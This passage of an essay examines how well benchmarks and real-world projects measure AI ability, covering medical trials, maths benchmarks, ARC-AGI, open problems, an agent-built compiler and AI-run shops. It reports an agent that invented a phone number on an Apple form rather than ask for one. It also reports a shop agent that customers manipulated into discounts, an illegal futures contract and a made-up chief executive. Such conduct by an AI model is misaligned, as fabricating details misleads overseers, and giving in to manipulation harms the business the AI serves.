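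Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomized trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, to see whether patients did better. From April to July 2025, 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, saw 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. About half of the officers had AI Consult, which ran on a May 2025 version of GPT-4o. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

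Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show a benefit, though a modest one is quite possible.

Treatment failures were so rare that even a useful tool could have produced this result. With about 4,670 patients in each group and a failure rate of 2%, the margin of error for the difference is roughly

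$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.02 \times 0.98}{4670}} \approx 0.0057$$

or 6 patients in 1,000, and somewhat more because each clinician saw many patients. A tool that prevented a quarter of all failures would help only 5 patients in 1,000. Agweyu and colleagues say that detecting modest effects on rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

Good advice also went unused, as in the Oxford study. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult raised its most serious alert and judged its advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The experts thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

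### Better notes, but not clearly better care

The Kenyan trial did find that clinicians with AI wrote better notes. In a sample of 2,000 visits, reviewers were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan these clinicians recorded. A study in Nigeria gives reason to doubt that better notes mean better care.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two clinics examined patients, wrote a care plan for each, and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic examined the same patients and later compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. Other doctors, from a university and its teaching hospital, judged some of the plans from the written notes alone.

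The doctors who read the notes preferred the plans revised with AI, but the doctors who had seen the patients found little or no improvement. Laboratory tests gave mixed results. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anemia and urinary tract infections, and they were no better at finding patients who had these conditions.

The health workers overwhelmingly found the feedback helpful and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. But the model's recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as toward it. Missing information was only a small part of the problem, since the feedback improved only slightly when the researchers gave the model the symptoms the physician had recorded. In this case the AI's advice itself seems to have been weak.

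Reviewing notes has the same flaw as automatic tests in programming. A plan can be consistent with everything in the notes and still be wrong for the patient if the health worker missed a symptom or didn't write it down. Most studies review notes because it is much cheaper than having a second physician examine every patient.

### Newer benchmarks grade conversations

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the older medical tests are now mostly saturated. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is among the harder replacements. It gives a model a conversation about health, usually with a patient, and another AI model grades the reply against criteria written by physicians. These criteria cover communication and awareness of context as well as accuracy, so a model can gain points by asking for a missing fact.

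OpenAI has published scores for the full test, for a set of its hardest conversations, and for criteria that at least two physicians validated:

| Part of HealthBench | GPT-4o | GPT-5 (thinking) |
|---|---|---|
| Full test | 32.0% | 67.2% |
| Hard conversations | 0.0% | 46.2% |
| Validated criteria | 88.7% | 95.7% |

GPT-4o scored from 0% to 89% depending on which conversations and criteria counted, so any single score is weak evidence of how good its advice is. The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is more informative because it appears in all three rows. *GAPS* (2025) also criticizes the criteria's weights because people chose them by hand, without formally linking them to the strength of the medical evidence.

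GPT-4o's HealthBench score of 32% is close to the success rate of its users in the Oxford study, but this is a coincidence, because the score is a share of the points available for a reply and the success rate is a share of people who named a relevant condition. The similarity is therefore not evidence that HealthBench predicts real use better than exams do. To test how well HealthBench predicts real use, researchers would have to repeat the Oxford study with several models whose HealthBench scores differ widely, and nobody appears to have done so.

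It may do better than MedQA because it rewards asking for context, which would have helped in many of the Oxford conversations. But it grades what the model writes, not what the user does next. A model could get full marks for a list of possible causes even if most people would choose the wrong one from it.

OpenAI's next version, HealthBench Professional, covers conversations with clinicians. The Decoder reports that OpenAI deliberately included more hard cases, and that about a third of the examples came from doctors trying to expose the models' weaknesses. GPT-5.4, in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, still scored 59.0, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers to health questions above other physicians' answers.

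OpenAI has an obvious interest in these results, but they are good evidence that AI's written answers have improved a lot since the Oxford study. They don't show how much of that improvement reaches patients. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reports that most research on chatbots for checking symptoms relies on what people say about the chatbots or intend to do, so this research won't settle the question soon.

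Trials also tend to test old models. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, examined 11,628 papers and found only 84 randomized trials. The median trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for preprints.

The data suggest that this lag comes mostly from researchers' choice of model rather than from slow research. Of the randomized trials that named a model, 62% tested one from a family that its developer no longer updated. The rest, only 22 trials, used models about as recent as those in other kinds of study. Researchers could therefore produce much more current evidence by choosing newer models at the start, or by designing trials in which they can replace the model partway through.

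## Tests built from problems models fail, and open problems in mathematics

OpenAI deliberately put more hard cases into HealthBench Professional, so models probably score lower on it than they would on ordinary health questions. Some benchmark builders go further and keep only questions that leading models get wrong. This lowers scores, and it can also make models appear to improve when they haven't.

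### Questions that leading models got wrong

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, was once a standard test of language models. After models passed 90% on it, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder replacement. Experts around the world wrote the questions, and the organizers tried each one on leading models and rejected those the models answered correctly. Two rounds of human review followed. The finished test has 2,500 questions, with an emphasis on mathematics.

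Humanity's Last Exam selects for tractability too. Each question must have one known answer that a program can easily check and that nobody could quickly find online. Phan and colleagues therefore say only that a high score would suggest expert ability on closed-ended academic questions.

The best score when the test was released in early 2025 was 13.4%, according to the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports that all reported scores were still below 30% in June 2025. By April 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 had reached 44.7%.

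A difficulty filter tends to let faulty questions through. If the official answer is wrong, a model that gives the right answer appears to fail, so the question stays in. If 30 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong official answer, and a model can answer 70% of the other 970, the filter keeps all 30 faulty questions and 291 sound ones, so the faulty share rises from 3% to about 9%. Human reviewers should catch some of the faulty questions, but these can still be common among the tasks that models fail, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed.

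Keeping only questions that models fail can also make the models look overconfident. Phan and colleagues report that models gave wrong answers with high confidence, with calibration errors (the gap between how sure a model is and how often it is right) above 70%. Some of that error could come from the selection. If a model is 80% sure of each of its answers to 100 questions and gets 80 right, its confidence matches its accuracy. But a test made up of only the 20 questions it got wrong would show a calibration error of 80%.

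### How the filter creates apparent progress

Models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so they may fail a question once and then get it right. In an invented example, a test builder tries 1,000 candidate questions on one model and keeps those it fails. The model has a 50% chance of solving each question in one half of the candidates and a 10% chance of solving each question in the other half.

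| Candidate questions | Number | Failed once, so kept | Solved on a second try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved 50% of the time | 500 | 250 | 125 |
| Solved 10% of the time | 500 | 450 | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 170 |

The model scores 0% on the questions when the builder selects them, because the builder has thrown out every question the model solved. If the same model takes the finished test a week later, it solves 170 of the 700 questions, or about 24%. A new model that was no better would score about the same, and a chart would show a rise of 24 points.

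More generally, let *μ* be the model's average success rate on the candidates and *σ*² the variance of that rate from question to question. Its expected score on the second try is

$$\mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\mu}$$

In the example, *μ* is 0.3 and *σ*² is 0.04, which gives 0.243. If all the questions were equally hard for the model, *σ*² would be zero and the second score would be 30%, the same as on the unfiltered candidates, because the filter would have removed only questions the model had answered correctly by luck. At the other extreme, a model that always solves some questions and never solves the rest would score 0% again.

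Builders can shrink the effect by requiring a model to fail each question more times. If they keep only questions that the model fails five times in a row, it scores about 12% on the sixth try. Testing several models also shrinks the effect, but by less if the models tend to fail the same questions.

The jump also happens only once, between the attempt used to select the questions and the next attempt. It may account for part of the 13.4% score on Humanity's Last Exam, but it can't explain the later rise to 44.7%.

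### Hard mathematics with short answers

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 to test mathematics much harder than that in most exams. Mathematicians wrote new problems that could take an expert hours or days, but each needed an answer that a program could check, such as a large number. This ruled out problems that ask for a proof, which is what mathematicians mostly produce. A model could also sometimes find the right number without being able to show why it was right.

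Leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems when the test was released. Todd, whose review of AI forecasts found that most people had underestimated progress, predicted that models would solve 32% by the end of 2026. They reached 94% in September.

Benchmark builders who run out of problems that experts can solve can turn to problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* project now includes a set of open problems, each with a program that can recognize a solution. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows and columns in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. No one knew of such a grid when Epoch AI chose the problem, but a computer can check a proposed one almost instantly by comparing every pair of rows. Epoch AI says that such problems are hard to devise, but that it can test many models on them once it has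 them.

Some mathematics tests have used human graders. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' proofs. Models won gold medals, so by then they could write proofs and not only short answers. Epoch AI recommends grading AI work this way in other fields where people already judge each other's work.

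### Puzzles that people find easy

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI in 2019. It uses puzzles instead of expert questions. The test-taker sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Special knowledge doesn't help, and people take about 30 seconds per puzzle.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the best program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the ARC puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of simple operations. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 competition, still short of the 85% needed for the main prize.

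*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says each version of ARC-AGI is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", and the ARC Prize Foundation builds a new one as models improve. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on the original puzzles and 3% on the second version. Because the result depends so much on which puzzles are chosen, neither score is a good measure of the model's general reasoning ability.

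Puzzles described as "easy for humans" can still be hard for many people. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the series, reports that panels of experts could solve every task in the second version, while the average test-taker solved 60%. For the third version, ten members of the public try each puzzle, and the Foundation considers it for the benchmark if at least two of them solve it completely. The Foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the puzzles is therefore true of people as a group, but if three out of ten people solved each one, the average person would score 30%.

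ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and even what counts as winning. An agent's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes:

$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here *a* is the agent's number of actions and *h* is the number taken by a fairly efficient person who completed the level. Because the ratio *h*/*a* is squared, an agent that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

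When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. The Foundation stops an agent after about five times as many actions as a typical person needs, so an agent that barely finished every level in time would still score about 4%. Models scoring below 1% must have left most levels unfinished, which explains their low scores more than the harsh scoring does. Several generations of models have appeared since the test came out, so these scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

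Official scores also exclude special preparation. The Foundation hired researchers to build "harnesses", software that gives a model instructions and tools, using three of the public games as examples. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a different public game but stayed at 0% on another. A model can evidently see the grid and use the controls well enough to win some of these games. The Foundation excludes this help because it did not reliably carry over from one game to another.

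The ARC Prize Foundation believes that developers trained models, deliberately or not, on tasks like those in the first two versions of ARC-AGI. When it tested Gemini 3, the model's written reasoning used the puzzles' color code (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt had not mentioned it. Since a program can check solutions, a developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, try to solve them and train on the successful attempts. Like chess, ARC-AGI's puzzles were convenient to grade but hard for AI for years. Tasks that are convenient to grade may become easy for AI sooner than others.

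### From olympiad medals to open problems

Scores on these tests could rise because AI is getting better at mathematics and reasoning, or because developers are getting better at preparing models for the tests. Open problems in mathematics help tell these explanations apart. Mathematicians posed them long before today's AI models existed, because they wanted to know the answers, and nobody could put the solutions in a model's training data.

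In early 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt said in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that an olympiad gold medal was a good baseline for what leading models could do. AI had by then helped to resolve only a few open problems. On August 1, Willison (2026) reported that OpenAI had spent less than $2,000 each to solve ten problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade. He pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

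By 2026, many of AI's best-known mathematical results were on questions posed by Paul Erdős, a prolific 20th-century mathematician. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) described mathematicians trying to work out what made these problems unusual, in order to understand how AI might change the rest of the field. AI's success would be much less impressive if it could solve only Erdős's style of question.

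OpenAI's next release largely settled that. On October 6 it published 722 papers on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the problems were fully solved and another 27% solved in special cases. This time the number of attempts was public too. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it got results on about 9% and full solutions to about 6%. An earlier announcement had reported a success rate of 45%, so the rate clearly depends a lot on which problems a company tries.

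One result concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which many people consider the most famous open problem in mathematics. It is about the zeros of a function that determines how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The zeros in question all lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis says they are all on its center line. Until October, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the edge of the strip. OpenAI's model ruled them out in the outer eighth on each side. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis with internal Claude models.

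### Counting the famous problems

A company can choose which successes to announce, so a fixed list of problems gives a better idea of how far AI has come. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four.

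This ranking has little to do with whether a problem suits AI, since papers mention a problem because it is important or because many people have worked on it. Past work could help AI a little, because a model can learn from a large literature of partial results. But mathematicians had the same literature and resolved far fewer of the problems in over three decades.

Open problems were also selected because they were hard, but hard for people rather than models. The list excludes the problems mathematicians solved, some of which might have been hard for AI, so the count doesn't show that AI is better than people at mathematics in general. In the invented example, though, repeated failures removed most of the questions that had survived by bad luck. Similarly, many mathematicians have tried the most famous problems, so few can still be open just because nobody tried the right idea. We can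 be much less sure of this for an obscure question that two people once looked at.

One possible explanation for AI's success is that it mostly finds counterexamples. A single counterexample disproves a claim about all whole numbers, and a computer can search through candidates much faster than a person. If most of the results were counterexamples, they might be better evidence of computing power than of reasoning.

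djbinder checked this among the 300 most-discussed problems. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share in OpenAI's October release, with 78 counterexamples among 372 results (21%). The two figures probably overlap, since djbinder's period includes that release. But both suggest that AI relies on counterexamples no more than people do.

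AI is also making progress on important problems according to a different ranking, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026). ProofAtlas has language models compare pairs of problems and combines their judgments into a list ordered by importance. By Leech and colleagues' count, the October release included results on 90 of the 500. Language models' judgments of importance may be odd, so djbinder's method, which depends on what researchers write about, seems better.

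### Discoveries outside mathematics

Mathematics may be a special case. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) used public data up to August to look for faster progress in several fields, checking whether the rate of discovery had changed around the start of 2026. It counted all discoveries, with or without AI.

Discoveries of security flaws rose sharply. The maintainers of OpenSSL, software that encrypts much internet traffic, disclosed 6 flaws in 2025 and 39 in roughly the first seven months of 2026. AI had found at least 18 of the 39. From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, the number of known flaws rose 45%, but the number of flaws that attackers used rose only 10%. That could mean the flaws AI finds are less important, or it could reflect a delay, since attackers often take months or years to exploit a new flaw.

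In mathematics, METR found only "somewhat" faster progress. Researchers posted 743 preprints in combinatorics in July, up from 377 in January, but the number of papers is a poor measure of discovery. METR also checked five well-known lists of open problems, including David Hilbert's from 1900, and found that three problems had been solved with AI in 2026, which it called weak evidence of acceleration. The study's cautious conclusion about mathematics is out of date because OpenAI's October release and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came after it.

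METR found no clear acceleration in progress on optimization problems, where the aim is to improve a number such as a program's running time. It examined seven series of records, including the time needed to train a small language model, the strength of the chess program Stockfish, and the best proven limit on the number of steps needed to multiply large matrices. AI had contributed to two of the seven, but neither showed a clear change in pace.

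This is surprising if AI progresses fastest where a program can check the result, because all seven series are easy to measure. METR calls it a puzzle and suggests several explanations. People may have spent far more on using AI to find security flaws, AI companies may keep their own efficiency gains secret, or some kinds of problem may be harder for language models. Some of the records may also be close to the best possible, leaving AI little to improve. Whatever the reason, being easy to check was evidently not enough by itself to speed up progress.

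In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) found little sign by June that science as a whole had sped up. Papers did not contain more theorems, tables or figures than before, and mathematical papers did not contain fewer errors. The number of papers grew fastest in AI, and many of those papers were about language models. Brand's data predate the main wave of mathematical results, and a count of theorems would not show whether they had become more important. But most science depends on experiments and on the judgment of other scientists, so we should not expect it to speed up as mathematics did just because models became better at proofs.

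### What the discoveries suggest about other work

Models won olympiad medals in 2025, solved nearly all of FrontierMath by September 2026 and resolved dozens of major open problems in the second half of that year. If they had only learned to pass mathematics tests, their scores would have kept rising while the famous problems stayed open. Test results in mathematics were, if anything, an early sign of the progress on open problems. This is strong evidence against the view that high scores come only from tractable problems, and against contamination as their main explanation.

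The evidence is much weaker for work that is hard to check. An open problem usually has a precise statement, needs nothing from outside mathematics and has an answer that is right or wrong. These are the main properties that the tractability filter requires of a benchmark task, even though nobody chose the problems for a test. The discoveries show that AI's success on checkable work (rate *B* in the earlier calculation) extends to some extremely hard problems, but they provide almost no evidence about *U*, its success rate on the rest.

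The ARC Prize Foundation made a related argument in the spring, writing that AI can automate any field in which a model has enough background knowledge and gets exact feedback on whether it is correct. Mathematics meets both conditions unusually well, so if the argument is right, we would expect discoveries like those made later in the year.

However, some proofs take a lot of work to check. Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof, can check a proof only after somebody has translated it into Lean's formal language. In the October release, 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Mathematicians have to read the others, and within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. A person also needs to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. This can be quick, even when the paper is long. OpenAI's paper on the Riemann zeros has 199 pages,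 but the Lean statement of its result is nine lines long.

Somebody also has to decide which problems are worth solving. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) compares good open problems to drinking water in a country surrounded by ocean. Anyone can invent endless new problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but most are too easy, too hard or unconnected to anything else. AI is now using up a supply of good problems that people built up over generations. Posing more good problems takes judgment, as did the evaluation-design task on which models fell short of METR's standard.

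The discoveries may also take a long time to affect other work. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. One is a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which is used throughout engineering, but the speedup is far too small to matter in practice. Aaronson still expects some of the ideas to become useful once people understand them, and he thinks critics who dwell on immediate uses misunderstand how mathematics progresses.

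Reliable checking also makes a low success rate acceptable. OpenAI's model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost per result at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, OpenAI spent about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution, which is very cheap for a problem that experts had been unable to solve. When Lean can reject the bad proofs, failed attempts add little expense beyond computing. By contrast, a law firm that received 4,000 AI-written contracts, 6% of them sound, would have to pay lawyers to read them all.

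## Whole projects in the real world: an app, a compiler and a shop

OpenAI's model failed at most of the open mathematics problems it tried, but its successes still mattered. In May 2026 Kapoor and colleagues gave the difference between a model's average and best performance as one reason benchmarks can understate what AI can do, as well as overstate it.

If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

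$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model with a 10% success rate has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts, which is useful if someone can easily tell which attempt worked.

Benchmarks also have small budgets for each task. The compiler described below cost about $20,000 to build, so a benchmark with 500 tasks of that size would cost $10 million to run on each model.

Finally, agents can fail for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. A website may show a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots), or a service may limit how many requests it accepts. If a model can do 80% of the tasks but these obstacles stop a quarter of its attempts, it will score 60%. A person could clear many of them in a minute, but doing so for hundreds of tasks would be tedious.

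These are good reasons to distrust low scores, but they concern how researchers run the tasks, not which tasks they choose, so the tractability filter remains. A benchmark can underrate a model on the tasks it contains and still leave out the work the model does worst.

### What counts as an open-world evaluation

Kapoor and colleagues propose open-world evaluations as a complement to benchmarks. They describe them along five dimensions:

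- **Openness:** the agent deals with live users, services or platforms.
- **Complexity and duration:** the work would take a person days or weeks.
- **Number of tasks:** there are only one or a few.
- **Human intervention:** people may help with obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability being tested.
- **Method:** researchers mainly read the logs of what the agent did, and don't rely on a single score.

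An evaluation doesn't need to meet all five. An experiment in which Claude played a Pokémon game counts, even though the game was closed off from the outside world. Anthropic's use of agents to find security flaws in Firefox was real work, but its main purpose was to fix the browser. Kapoor and colleagues count such work only if someone systematically documents what the agent did.

These projects are mostly meant to give early warning, because something an agent can do today with a large budget and some help may soon be cheap and common.

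### An app in Apple's App Store

Kapoor and colleagues run a series of these evaluations called CRUX. In the first, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They kept the app simple because they were more interested in the publishing process, which includes security certificates, screenshots, a privacy policy, questionnaires and Apple's review. Coding benchmarks rarely include these steps.

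The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a program that lets a model operate a computer for long periods. The researchers spent about eight hours setting up a virtual Mac and the necessary accounts, and did two practice runs that stopped before submission. In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

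People intervened five times. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of these to Apple's rules or an OpenClaw crash. The fifth was avoidable because the researchers had already given the agent the login details it couldn't find. After they reminded it, it found a stored key and carried on.

The logs also showed that the agent invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. The researchers had told it that they would judge it on how much avoidable help it needed, which may have encouraged this. Nobody could have seen the problem from the finished app, and a grader that only checked whether the app was published would have given the agent full marks.

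The experiment cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on developing and submitting the app. The rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had made a decision, so the total is a poor measure of how hard the work was. The checks cost $35 an hour at first, which would have come to $8,400 over ten days. Without being told to, the agent then handed them to other agents and began keeping shorter notes, which cut the cost to $3 an hour.

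The app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its App Store picture has obvious formatting errors, so Apple's approval was evidently a lenient test of quality. The reviewers raised no serious objections, so the agent never had to respond to criticism. Still, it dealt with a real company's forms, accounts and security checks, which is good evidence that agents can do more than tidy tasks in a closed test environment.

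### A compiler built by 16 agents

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, who works at Anthropic, describes how he had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write one for the programming language C in early 2026. Each agent picked a task, claimed it by writing a small file, made its changes, merged them with the other agents' work and moved on to another task.

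After two weeks and just under $20,000, the agents had produced 100,000 lines of code. The compiler could build the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), several other large programs and the video game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites. The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't look up an existing compiler, though the model had presumably seen some in training.

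Carlini spent most of his own effort on tests and feedback. He writes that the program checking the agents' work has to be nearly perfect, or they will solve the wrong problem. When they reached the Linux kernel, all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug and kept overwriting each other's fixes. To solve this, Carlini compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established C compiler, and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed to run, the fault had to involve the files built with the new compiler, and recompiling some of those with GCC narrowed it down further. Each agent could then work on a different bug, which was possible only because a working C compiler already existed.

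The new compiler has serious weaknesses. Even with all its optimizations turned on, it produces less efficient programs than GCC does with all of its turned off. It still needs GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because the agents' version of that step came to over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Toward the end, new features and fixes frequently broke things that had worked, and Carlini tried hard to fix this but did not fully succeed.

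Reactions varied with the standard people used. According to Kapoor and colleagues, enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics compared the result with what a competent compiler engineer would build. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarizes a review of the code by Chris Lattner, who created widely used compiler software. Lattner was generally impressed, but argued that design and judgment become more important as AI takes over writing code.

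Carlini had also given the project to earlier models, which provides some evidence of the trend. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't build any large real programs. Opus 4.6, the next version, produced one that could build many. Some of the improvement may have come from running the agents as a team.

The compiler was a much longer job than most benchmark tasks, but it was just as easy to check. It is therefore strong evidence that agents can work for weeks on well-specified projects, but weak evidence about work that nobody can test automatically.

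### Rebuilding old games, and how much work is like it

Studios usually sell video games as machine code and keep the readable source code secret. Some hobbyists reconstruct a game's source code piece by piece. They can compile each piece and compare the result with the original machine code. If the two match exactly, the piece works the same way as the original.

Decompiling a video game used to take teams of volunteers years. By October 2026 hobbyists were using AI to do it, as 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...*, and on October 15 the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026) explains that decompilation suits agents because a program can compare the result with the original.

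People had spent years on these reconstructions because they wanted them, not to test AI, so a task can be easy to check and still be worth doing. But an exact match doesn't guarantee readable code. An agent could give every part of the program a meaningless name and still pass the check, and the result would be much less useful to someone who wanted to modify the game.

An automatic comparison of this kind requires a correct result to exist already. Some paid work meets this condition, such as translating an old program into a newer language or replacing a supplier's software with a company's own. Kapoor and colleagues describe a project in which an engineer at Cloudflare used Claude to rebuild Next.js, a toolkit for making websites, in about a week. The rebuild cost about $1,100 and reproduced 94% of the original's functions. The work relied heavily on existing tests, and outsiders later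 found security weaknesses that those tests had evidently not covered. Lattner's review describes rewriting and translating code as a large category of engineering that AI is starting to automate.

But people mostly pay for things they don't have yet, such as a new logo or next week's lesson, and no correct version of these exists to compare the work with. Even in software, most of the work isn't coding. So jobs with a ready-made answer are probably a small share of paid work, though more common in programming than in most occupations.

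That share isn't fixed, because people can build a checker where none exists. Suppose it takes 40 hours to write a program that checks a certain kind of report, and the checker then lets AI save two hours on every report. After 20 reports, it has saved as much time as it took to write. Building a checker makes sense for work that is repeated many times or for a very large project like the compiler, but not for most one-off jobs. The example also assumes that a program can recognize a good report.

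### A shop with difficult customers

Running a shop can't be checked against an existing answer, and customers may try to take advantage of whoever runs it. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claude chose the products, set prices and talked to customers over Slack. Andon Labs' staff stocked it and acted as the wholesaler.

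The shop lost money, and Anthropic's *Project Vend* explains why. When someone offered the agent $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. For a while it told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were almost all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, it announced that it would abolish discount codes, then brought them back within days.

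The second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December follow-up, reports that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. The agent now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, but other things had changed too. It could see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before answering requests. Customers had also begun to tire of asking for discounts. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from better models.

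Adding a second agent as the manager may have been a mistake. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them and tripled the number of refunds.

The shopkeeper also remained easy to fool. One employee persuaded both agents to prepare a contract to buy onions at a later date for a fixed price, a type of contract that has been illegal in the United States since 1958. Another claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a name for the manager. After further prompting, the agent announced that an employee named Mihir was the new chief executive. Anthropic suspects that many of these problems come from training models to be helpful, which made the agents act like a friend who wants to be nice.

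A simulation would probably have missed some of this, because real people keep thinking of new tricks. Andon Labs has a simulation of the business, called Vending-Bench, but Anthropic says simulations can only partly predict how agents will do in the real world.

Andon Labs then opened a proper store in San Francisco in April 2026, giving an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. It ordered too many candles, according to the title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Both reports date from the store's first weeks, too early to judge whether it could make a profit.

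Accounts of such projects can make agents sound more independent than they are. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, says the original idea was to let an agent run a business with no human input. But people did all the physical work, and Anthropic says even in the second phase the agents needed a great deal of human support, partly to get them out of trouble with customers.

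### Two research papers that failed

Princeton University describes a plan to run a new CRUX experiment every one or two months. The team's next major experiment after the app tested whether agents could do AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers.

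The two papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all of the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines. Before the results were known, 9 of 11 collaborators predicted that technical errors would stop the agents.

The agents' research decisions were much worse. Their first ideas resembled the authors', but they dropped the ambitious ones after small tests, often on artificial data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents could ask AI reviewers for criticism, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the project. They also stopped with more than half of their $3,000 budget unspent.

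Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's Codex software. The model made many of the same mistakes, but it used up its budget in just over two days.

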